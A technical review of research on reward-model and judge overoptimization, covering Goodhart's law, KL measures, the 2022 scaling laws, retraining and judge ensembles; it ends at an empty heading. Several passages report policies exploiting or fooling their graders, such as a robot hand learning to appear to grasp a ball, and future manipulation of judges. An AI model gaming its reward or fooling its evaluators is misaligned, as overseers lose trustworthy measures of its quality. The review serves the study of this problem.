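# Whether larger and more capable reward models and judges resist overoptimization

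## What overoptimization is and how resistance to it is measured

In machine learning, overoptimization means continuing to raise a system's score on an imperfect measure after the quality it is supposed to measure has started to decline. The term is used mostly in language model training. Developers want qualities such as helpfulness or clear writing, which no simple program can check, and paying people to grade every response would cost too much. So they have a second model grade the responses and adjust the first model to raise its grades. The second model only approximates what people want, and with enough optimization its errors begin to show in the first model's responses.

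A medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the typical pattern of overoptimization. For about 240 training steps, the scores from the grading model and an independent reference rose together. The reference score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the grading model's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, and by step 600 the trained model was worse than at step 240.

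An obvious remedy for overoptimization is a better grader, such as one that is larger, is trained on more data, or reasons before it gives a score. Testing this remedy requires measuring how strongly training has optimized against the grader and having a separate grader evaluate the resulting outputs.

### Policies, judges and rewards

The model in training is the policy. It receives a prompt and writes a response. A judge reads both and returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm then shifts the policy's probabilities toward the kinds of response that earned more. The usual objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is to maximize

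E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the judge's reward for response y to prompt x, the KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. When β is zero, the objective includes only the judge's reward.

The classic judge is a reward model, a language model with an added output that produces a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses, labeled with which one people preferred, until it usually gives the preferred response the higher score. *RM-R1* (2025) distinguishes these scalar models from generative judges, which give their verdict in text, and from reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first. Judges that answer in text can also give scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had their judges give a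 whole-number score from 0 to 9. To get a finer-grained score, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it.

A verifier decides only whether an answer is correct or whether a response meets a stated criterion. Some verifiers are programs, such as unit tests for code, and others are language models that apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Wang and colleagues count verifiers as proxies because a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation, even though such a check looks safer than a general impression of quality.

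Learned judges also have to grade text unlike anything in their training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a model choosing among V word pieces at each of H steps can produce V^H different responses, and that any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. Early in training, the policy writes text similar to what the judge learned from. As training proceeds, the policy moves away from that text, and the judge has to extrapolate.

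### Two ways of applying pressure

Exploiting a judge does not require any training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Although this method is crude, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the policy itself, so it can move the policy much further from its starting point.

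Researchers measure that distance as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response sampled from the optimized policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. They then average the results over many responses. The unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. A divergence of zero means the policy hasn't changed. Sampling from the starting policy and keeping only a class of responses that appears about once in 22,000 tries gives a divergence of ten nats.

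For best-of-n there is a short formula. Rank everything the starting policy might write from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by the judge's score. A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), and this is also the factor by which selection has made that rank likelier. The average logarithm of the factor is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, which works out at −1/n. Hence

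KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000 it gives 11.0 − 1.0, or about 10 nats. Sixty times as much sampling adds only about four nats, so best-of-n suits light optimization. OpenAI estimated that under reinforcement learning, in tasks such as summarization, the true objective began to fall at around 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL. In their simplest counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a judge prefers 1. Even if the selected output were always 1, the true KL would be only log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is close to the true KL when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats,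 as with long free-form responses. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the bound is already loose at about 20 samples.

KL distances in nats are also not directly comparable between methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve a policy and to overoptimize it. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, and those changes still count toward KL. A peak at 8 nats under reinforcement learning therefore reflects a different amount of optimization pressure on the judge than a peak at 8 nats under best-of-n.

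### A gold model in place of the human

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many measurements, and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the true measure of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the policy's responses. The gold model took no part in the optimization, so its scores show how far the proxy misdirected the policy. The results were regular enough for the researchers to fit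 simple curves to them.

One prompt in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

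The pothole example also shows a weakness of the design, which is that the gold model makes errors of its own. It rated the pothole slightly higher than a sponge, the correct answer to the riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also noted that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the proxy and gold models share an error, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve. Liu and colleagues used the same design with a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and some of their policies still learned to fool it. A falling gold score is therefore stronger evidence of overoptimization than a rising one is of its absence.

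### Why a proxy fails under pressure

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the adage treats as one.

- Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Whoever picks the highest scores picks good items and also lucky ones, so the winners are worse than their scores suggest. No inexact measure escapes this.
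- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. An instrument that reads wind speed correctly in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. Among judges, the standard case is length: if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.
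- Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the measure, or on something correlated with it, without affecting the goal. A teacher who alters grades has raised the grades and taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with its own aims. In the (possibly apocryphal) story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

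Noise is the easiest of these to work out exactly. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Then the expected gold score of a response with a given proxy score is

expected gold = proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold variance and the noise variance are both 1, a response that scores 3 on the proxy has an expected gold score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. With a better judge, whose noise variance is 0.25, the expected gold score is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, so the shortfall from the proxy score drops from 1.5 to 0.6.

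In both cases, raising the proxy score to 6 doubles the expected gold score, to 3 and 4.8 respectively. The fraction in the formula always lies between 0 and 1, so the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, but by a smaller amount. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves out of the region where the proxy had learned to judge. They did not expect adversarial effects from the models of 2022, but warned that their trends might break down once models became capable of manipulating a judge.

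Some kinds of error in the proxy reward do more damage than others. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent and has light tails (extreme values are very rare, as in a normal distribution), true quality can rise without limit as optimization pressure grows. If the error has heavy tails, making huge values less rare, a policy can earn enormous proxy reward while its true quality stays at the starting level. The open reward models they sampled looked light-tailed, so they suspected that overoptimization in the earlier experiments occurred because the error depends on the quality of the response.

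One of their examples shows what can happen when the proxy's error depends on quality. True quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy adds noise of variance 4 to middling responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all the others exactly. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Mean quality is about 0.74 among responses that score above 1, but only about 0.34 among those that score above 3, because most of the latter are middling responses with large positive errors.

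Where a judge makes errors can thus matter more than how many it makes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) modelled a proxy that ranks the very best responses in reverse order and everything else correctly. The policy looked acceptable at small KL, but its win rate against the starting policy collapsed as KL grew. Such a judge could agree with the gold labels on nearly all of a fixed test set.

### Four meanings of resistance

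Researchers who report that a larger or more capable judge resists overoptimization may mean any of four results: a later turning point, a higher peak, a smaller gap between proxy and gold, or no downturn. A gain on one does not guarantee a gain on the others, so the results later in this report have to be read against all four.

A later turning point means that the gold score peaks after more optimization. Turning points can be soundly compared only within one optimization method, because KL divergence grows differently under reinforcement learning and best-of-n. If researchers measure optimization in training steps instead of nats of KL divergence, a judge that merely makes the policy change more slowly will also delay the peak.

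The height of the peak matters most to a developer who can stop optimizing there. Quality may peak at the same KL under two judges but reach quite different levels. Stopping at the peak requires a measure of quality independent of the judge, which a developer may not have outside a synthetic experiment.

The gap between proxy and gold scores measures how misleading the judge's score has become. In the noise example, the better judge shrank the gap by more than half, though there was no downturn to prevent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the gap changes whenever someone rescales or shifts the proxy's scores, and recommends reporting the proxy and gold scores alongside it. Subtracting the gap that existed before optimization helps distinguish a judge that was already badly calibrated from one whose errors training amplified.

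A gold curve that shows no downturn may still be rising or may have flattened. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A flattened gold curve shows the weak form but not the strong one. A test can also rule out a downturn only within the range of optimization pressure it applies. A best-of-1,000 test ends at 5.9 nats, so it would miss a peak at 8.

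The standard way to measure overoptimization is to compare mean proxy reward with mean gold reward on prompts held out from training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing means misses disagreements between the two rewards on the highest-scoring responses, which most influence what the policy learns next.

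## 2020 to 2022: the first scaling laws for reward-model size and data

Two teams had seen a learned judge fail under optimization before Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a gold model. A team at OpenAI paid people to rate policies at different stages of optimization. A team at Anthropic used a second learned judge to check the first, and tried judges of many sizes.

### Two forerunners

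In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which summary they preferred. To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers trained a range of policies against an earlier version of it, loosening the KL penalty from one policy to the next. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

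Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' judgments fell increasingly far below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. By 250 nats from its starting point, the policy wrote in a strange style. Its summary of a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Many of its other summaries also described somebody "stubbornly" doing something, followed by a rude plea for help. The researchers called these summaries low in quality, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Their final policies had moved only 14 to 18 nats.

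The team also used best-of-n to compare its reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. With up to 2,048 samples per post, ROUGE peaked after fewer samples than any of the three reward models, and at a much lower quality by the labelers' ratings. A better proxy delayed the peak and raised it, but the reward models differed from ROUGE in kind, not only in size.

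Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of reward-model size only on static accuracy. Across seven models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, each doubling of size added about 1.8 percentage points of agreement with labelers. Larger models did not do better on every test, however. Given a choice between a post's title and the same title written twice, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the single title 85% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model only 58% of the time. Adding a pointless "What should I do?" to the end of a summary lowered the larger model's score in 75% of cases, compared with 34% for the smaller one.

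In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) avoided collecting human ratings at every stage by splitting their human comparisons into a training half and a test half, as is standard in machine learning. They trained separate reward models on each half, then optimized policies against a training model and scored the results with the test models. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the training model's score rose above the test models' score.

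Bai and colleagues used policies and reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and ran two series of experiments. In one, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, and the small policies eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter test reward model. Either the small policy or the small reward model could have caused that result, but the first series helps separate the two because it trained policies of the same small sizes against the large reward model. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones.

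That conclusion needs some caution because the large test judge had the same size and kind of pretraining as the large training judge, so a mistake common to both would not appear as a disagreement. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two judges' failures might be correlated. Part of their evidence was that larger test judges separated strong policies from weak ones more sharply, but a judge can do that on ordinary responses and still have errors for a policy to find. In one example the researchers wrote by hand, their judges gave a much higher score to a fluent but inaccurate account of the US Electoral College than to an honest admission of not knowing the answer.

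Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during much of training, a regularity that shaped the later laws. They explained that a small change to a policy not yet optimized for the reward changes the average reward proportionally, while KL grows with the square of the change. For example, if a policy gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, raising the probability of A from 50% to 55% produces a KL of about 0.005 nats, and raising it to 60% produces a KL of about 0.02 nats. The larger shift doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL, so the gain per unit of √KL stays the same.

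### Two laws for the gold score

Gao and colleagues went further than either team by varying the size of the judge, holding everything else fixed, and tracing the whole rise and fall of quality. They used the gold-model design from the previous section. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the proxy judge from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and the prompts were a broad mix of everyday instructions. They set the KL penalty to zero in the reinforcement learning runs, except when studying the penalty itself.

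They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation better than the starting average. Following Bai and colleagues, they measured distance as d = √KL. Two simple formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. Under best-of-n, the average gain per unit of distance is α − βd, which falls linearly. Under reinforcement learning it is α − β log d, which falls more and more slowly, by β each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7. The values of α and β depend on both the judge and the method.

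Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement learning law has weaker support. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, they explained that they had chosen this formula after seeing all the data, and had then checked whether a fit to the early part of each run predicted the rest. The formula also cannot be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. They tried alternatives without this defect, but one that replaced log d with log(1 + d) extrapolated substantially worse.

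*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. These data therefore support a preference rate that rises and then falls with √KL more firmly than they support the formula's logarithm.

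Neither formula describes the proxy's score. That score rose roughly in line with d, but Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory fit, and their extrapolations were too low. The laws therefore predict the policy's gold score, but not the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

### Where the curves turn

Each law fixes the turning point and the height of the peak. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

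d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd

The second height comes from putting the turning point back into the law. There, α − β log d equals exactly β.

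Under best-of-n, halving β while holding α fixed doubles the peak gold score and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. Suppose that two judges both have α = 1, and that the weaker has β = 0.25 and the better one β = 0.125. The weaker judge's peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 1. The better judge's peak is at d = 4, or 16 nats, with a gold score of 2. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of samples needed to reach the peak rises from about 150 to about 24 million.

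| Samples (n) | KL in nats | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

A developer who uses the weaker judge to choose among 24 million sampled responses ends up with one no better than a random response. The law also predicts a downturn for the better judge, but few developers could afford enough samples to reach it.

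Under reinforcement learning, the turning point is even more sensitive to β because β appears in an exponent. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, again for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4 nats. Cutting β by a fifth, to 0.4, raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats. The decline after the peak is also slower in KL than under best-of-n. The gold score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL, compared with four times under best-of-n.

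### Larger reward models

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The trend was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by a similar amount. Under best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α for every reward model, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from its lower β. By the formulas above, a lower β with the same α means a later turning point and a higher peak.

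"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) interpreted the decline in β as a smooth improvement in robustness. It linked α to the Goodhart effect caused by ordinary noise in the proxy, and most of β to extremal Goodhart, so a lower β would mean that the reward model fails less badly on unfamiliar text.

The measured trend is better supported than this interpretation of it. Under Gao and colleagues' LessWrong forum post about the paper, one commenter doubted that Goodhart effects could separate so neatly into the terms of a formula. The reply defended the separation for one kind of noise but conceded that the rest was "a bit blurry". The 2023 version of the paper keeps the link between α and noise but omits the passage on β and robustness.

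The 2023 version adds that a synthetic experiment of this kind gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues expected the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size, likely because models of similar size share more of their errors, and the gold score cannot reveal shared errors. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model and came from the same family, while the smallest was 2,000 times smaller than the gold model. Some of the apparent robustness of the large proxies could therefore come from resemblance to the gold model rather than better judgment, but the experiment cannot show how much.

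The trend also leaves open whether a large enough reward model would remove overoptimization or only postpone it. If β kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and beyond that the law would no longer predict a downturn. If β levelled off above zero, every reward model would still have a point past which more optimization made results worse, however distant. Experiments with reward models of up to 3 billion parameters could not distinguish the two cases.

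### More data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They held the proxy at 12 million parameters in the reinforcement learning runs, and tried every combination of size and data for best-of-n. More data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above it, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

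"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested whether the small datasets had given the models too few training steps. It compared validation loss, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the response that the gold model preferred. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons barely lowered it, to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, gave 0.655. The gold scores followed the same pattern, so the models needed new examples rather than more training steps.

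Gao and colleagues did not find that larger models needed substantially fewer comparisons to get past the threshold, but they noted that this result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to their setup.

The coefficients α and β followed the amount of data less regularly than they followed model size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the relationship. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) later took up that omission. Even for static accuracy, the forerunners' results had differed on the relative value of size and data. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points, less than the 1.8 from doubling the model. Bai and colleagues fitted this formula to their helpfulness data:

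accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Doubling the data raises accuracy about twice as much as doubling the model, whereas for summaries doubling the model helped more. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on the summarization data, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they could not fit a simple trend. Whether more data or a larger model helps more seems to depend on the task and the source of the comparisons.

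Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss resist optimization equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If so, a developer could estimate a reward model's robustness by testing it on held-out comparisons, without running any optimization. They compared validation loss with the gold score at best-of-1,000 across many combinations of size and data, and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

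The evidence covers only one family of models, labels from a single gold model, and optimization up to 5.9 nats. The rule also cannot hold for every possible judge. *Chasing the Tail* provides a counterexample, a proxy that misranked only the very best responses.

### Larger policies and the KL penalty

A larger reward model might help little if the policy also grows and becomes better at finding the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The pattern was similar with a 3-billion-parameter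 proxy.

One explanation Gao and colleagues considered is that reinforcement learning reweights what the starting policy would already write. A larger policy would then start with a better model of how people answer such prompts, but would not optimize harder against the judge. The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a large policy with a small judge. However, it rests on only two policy sizes, which they listed as a limitation. Two sizes are too few to reveal a gradual trend, or a change that begins only with much more capable policies.

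The KL penalty helped less than its common use suggests. Stiennon and colleagues had included it partly to keep the policy from writing text too unlike what the reward model had seen in training. Bai and colleagues had used a very small penalty and suspected it might be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues varied its strength, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving closer to its starting point, but at any given KL the gold score was the same as without a penalty.

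In this setup, the KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, but it raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. The algorithm they used also has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

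The two optimization methods also looked more alike when compared by proxy score instead of KL. Gold scores under best-of-n and reinforcement learning followed similar paths as the proxy score rose, though reinforcement learning had a wider gap between proxy and gold scores at first and later reached a higher gold peak. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human raters, who judged policies from the two methods about equal in quality when the policies earned the same average reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved its policy further in KL.

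### Retraining the judge

Another way to resist overoptimization is to keep replacing the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores, as an optimized policy's responses do. They attributed this to a shortage of training data in that range. About once a week, they had people compare responses from the newest policies, added those comparisons to the data, and trained new reward models and policies.

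Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate what this would gain. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new judge for each round. Suppose too that α and β stay the same from round to round, and that the distances add up. The second assumption has some support, since √KL grew roughly in step with training time. Each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k such rounds gives

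R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Over the same distance d, k rounds give a gold score βd·log k higher than a single judge does. In the illustration above, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, one judge gives a peak gold score of 1.36 at 7.4 nats. Four rounds over the same distance would add 1.88, bringing the score to 3.24. The turning point would also move to four times the distance d.

The gain from retraining is proportional to β, so at a given distance it is largest when each judge is fragile. Retraining does not reduce the losses that α reflects, such as those from ordinary noise in the scores.

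The formula cannot hold for every number of rounds k, because the predicted score rises without limit as k grows and each round gets shorter. This rise comes from the infinitely steep start of the reinforcement learning law, which Gao and colleagues had already said was unrealistic. They expected the prediction to fail once the rounds became short enough, but did not know at what point. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, improvements began to level off after three rounds.

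### How far the laws carry over

Gao and colleagues fitted their laws on one set of prompts and one family of models, though they saw visually similar curves with WebGPT. An outside team later repeated part of the work with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The team used small models from the Pythia family as proxies and a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard, and found similar trends for both reward-model size and data. They had to add noise to 25% of the training labels to bring out the decline under best-of-n, because overoptimization was otherwise hard to observe with the number of samples they could feasibly draw. This fits the law, in which a judge with a low enough β reaches its turning point only at more samples than are ordinarily drawn.

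The laws also leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If labelers reward answers that only look right, a larger proxy will learn that preference more faithfully. Gao and colleagues cited a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A proxy that copied those labels perfectly would have a low β by their measure but would still reward this behavior.

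The last limitation of these scaling laws is that the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a judge. Gao and colleagues suggested that the smooth trends might break abruptly once manipulation appeared.

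## 2023 to 2025: ensembles, retraining and the limits of accuracy

Gao and colleagues had suggested, on weak evidence, that a reward model's validation loss predicts how well it resists optimization. Between 2023 and 2025, several teams found that tests on held-out comparisons poorly predicted what happened under optimization. Researchers also tried to protect judges by methods other than making them larger.

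*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* provided an early counterexample. The researchers trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data and changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The models differed slightly in validation loss, the usual test of a reward model. Under best-of-n, the model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

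In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied the problem with many more models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models of each size for every task. Reward models of the same size performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter reward models agreed with human labels 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

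The similarity disappeared once the judges were used to select responses. Two judges from different pretraining runs chose different summaries more than half the time when each picked the best of 16. In best-of-64, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored its selected summaries 2.21 points above unselected ones. Judges of the same size from other pretraining runs scored them only 1.68 points higher, or 76% of that gain. The share was 74% for the 770-million-parameter judges and 80% for the smallest. In a second task, helpful dialogue, it was 78% to 81% at all three sizes. Larger judges agreed with people more often, but the share did not rise noticeably with size.

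### Ensembles of judges

If judges with equal accuracy make different mistakes, combining several of them should cancel some of the mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles of five judges with three rules for combining their scores:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

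Suppose four judges give a response a score of 1, and the fifth gives it 6 because of an error that the policy has learned to exploit. The average is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 0. A sound response that all five judges score at 1.5 gets 1.5 under every rule, so only averaging ranks the exploiting response above it.

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In one version of the training data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They ran best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score eventually declined under averaging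 when the labels were noisy, but it did not decline under the two conservative rules with either set of labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it but prevented it only with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the quality of the final policy. The ensembles with the small penalty remained stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

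Ensembles still helped when the judges were larger. With noisy labels and best-of-n, responses chosen by the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat those chosen by single judges of the same size on 61% of prompts at 7 million parameters, 58% at 44 million and 74% at 1.3 billion. Under reinforcement learning, the figures were 59%, 63% and 63%. The largest judges changed the policy more slowly, so the researchers trained with them for longer. The ensembles' advantage was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000, so comparing judges after a fixed number of steps can hide a large judge's weaknesses.

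Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data rather than labels from a gold model. They compared five judges from one pretraining run with five from different runs. Their reference was a larger T5 model that they had trained on the same preferences. In best-of-64 on summaries, a single 770-million-parameter judge produced a win rate of 79.2% over the unoptimized policy. Averaging five judges from one pretraining run raised this to 81.4%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 85.0%. One 3-billion-parameter judge achieved 85.3%. The five smaller judges from different runs thus did about as well as a single judge with nearly the same total number of parameters, but they required five separate pretraining runs.

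The table shows the combined effects of size and ensembling in reinforcement learning on the same task. Scores are the reference model's average for the trained policy, and each ensemble averages the scores of five judges from different pretraining runs. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| KL penalty | One judge, 220M | One judge, 770M | One judge, 3B | Five judges, 220M | Five judges, 770M | Five judges, 3B |
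|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.37 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 | −0.34 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 | −0.82 | 2.04 | 2.37 |

With single judges, the policy's score peaked at a penalty of 0.1 for the smallest judge and 0.03 for the middle one, and was still rising at 0.01 for the largest. Larger judges therefore gave a later turning point and a higher peak with human labels too, as in the 2022 scaling laws. The ensemble of 770-million-parameter judges had no downturn in this range, but the ensemble of the smallest judges still did.

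Whether a downturn appears depends partly on the reference model. The T5 reference had been trained on the same preferences as the judges, so Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated the policies trained with 3-billion-parameter judges using PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those preferences. In the PaLM 2 evaluation, win rates under reinforcement learning declined as KL grew. On the dialogue task, even the T5 reference score fell slightly with a single 3-billion-parameter judge, from 2.32 to 2.25, as the penalty was reduced from 0.025 to 0.01.

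### Errors that all the judges share

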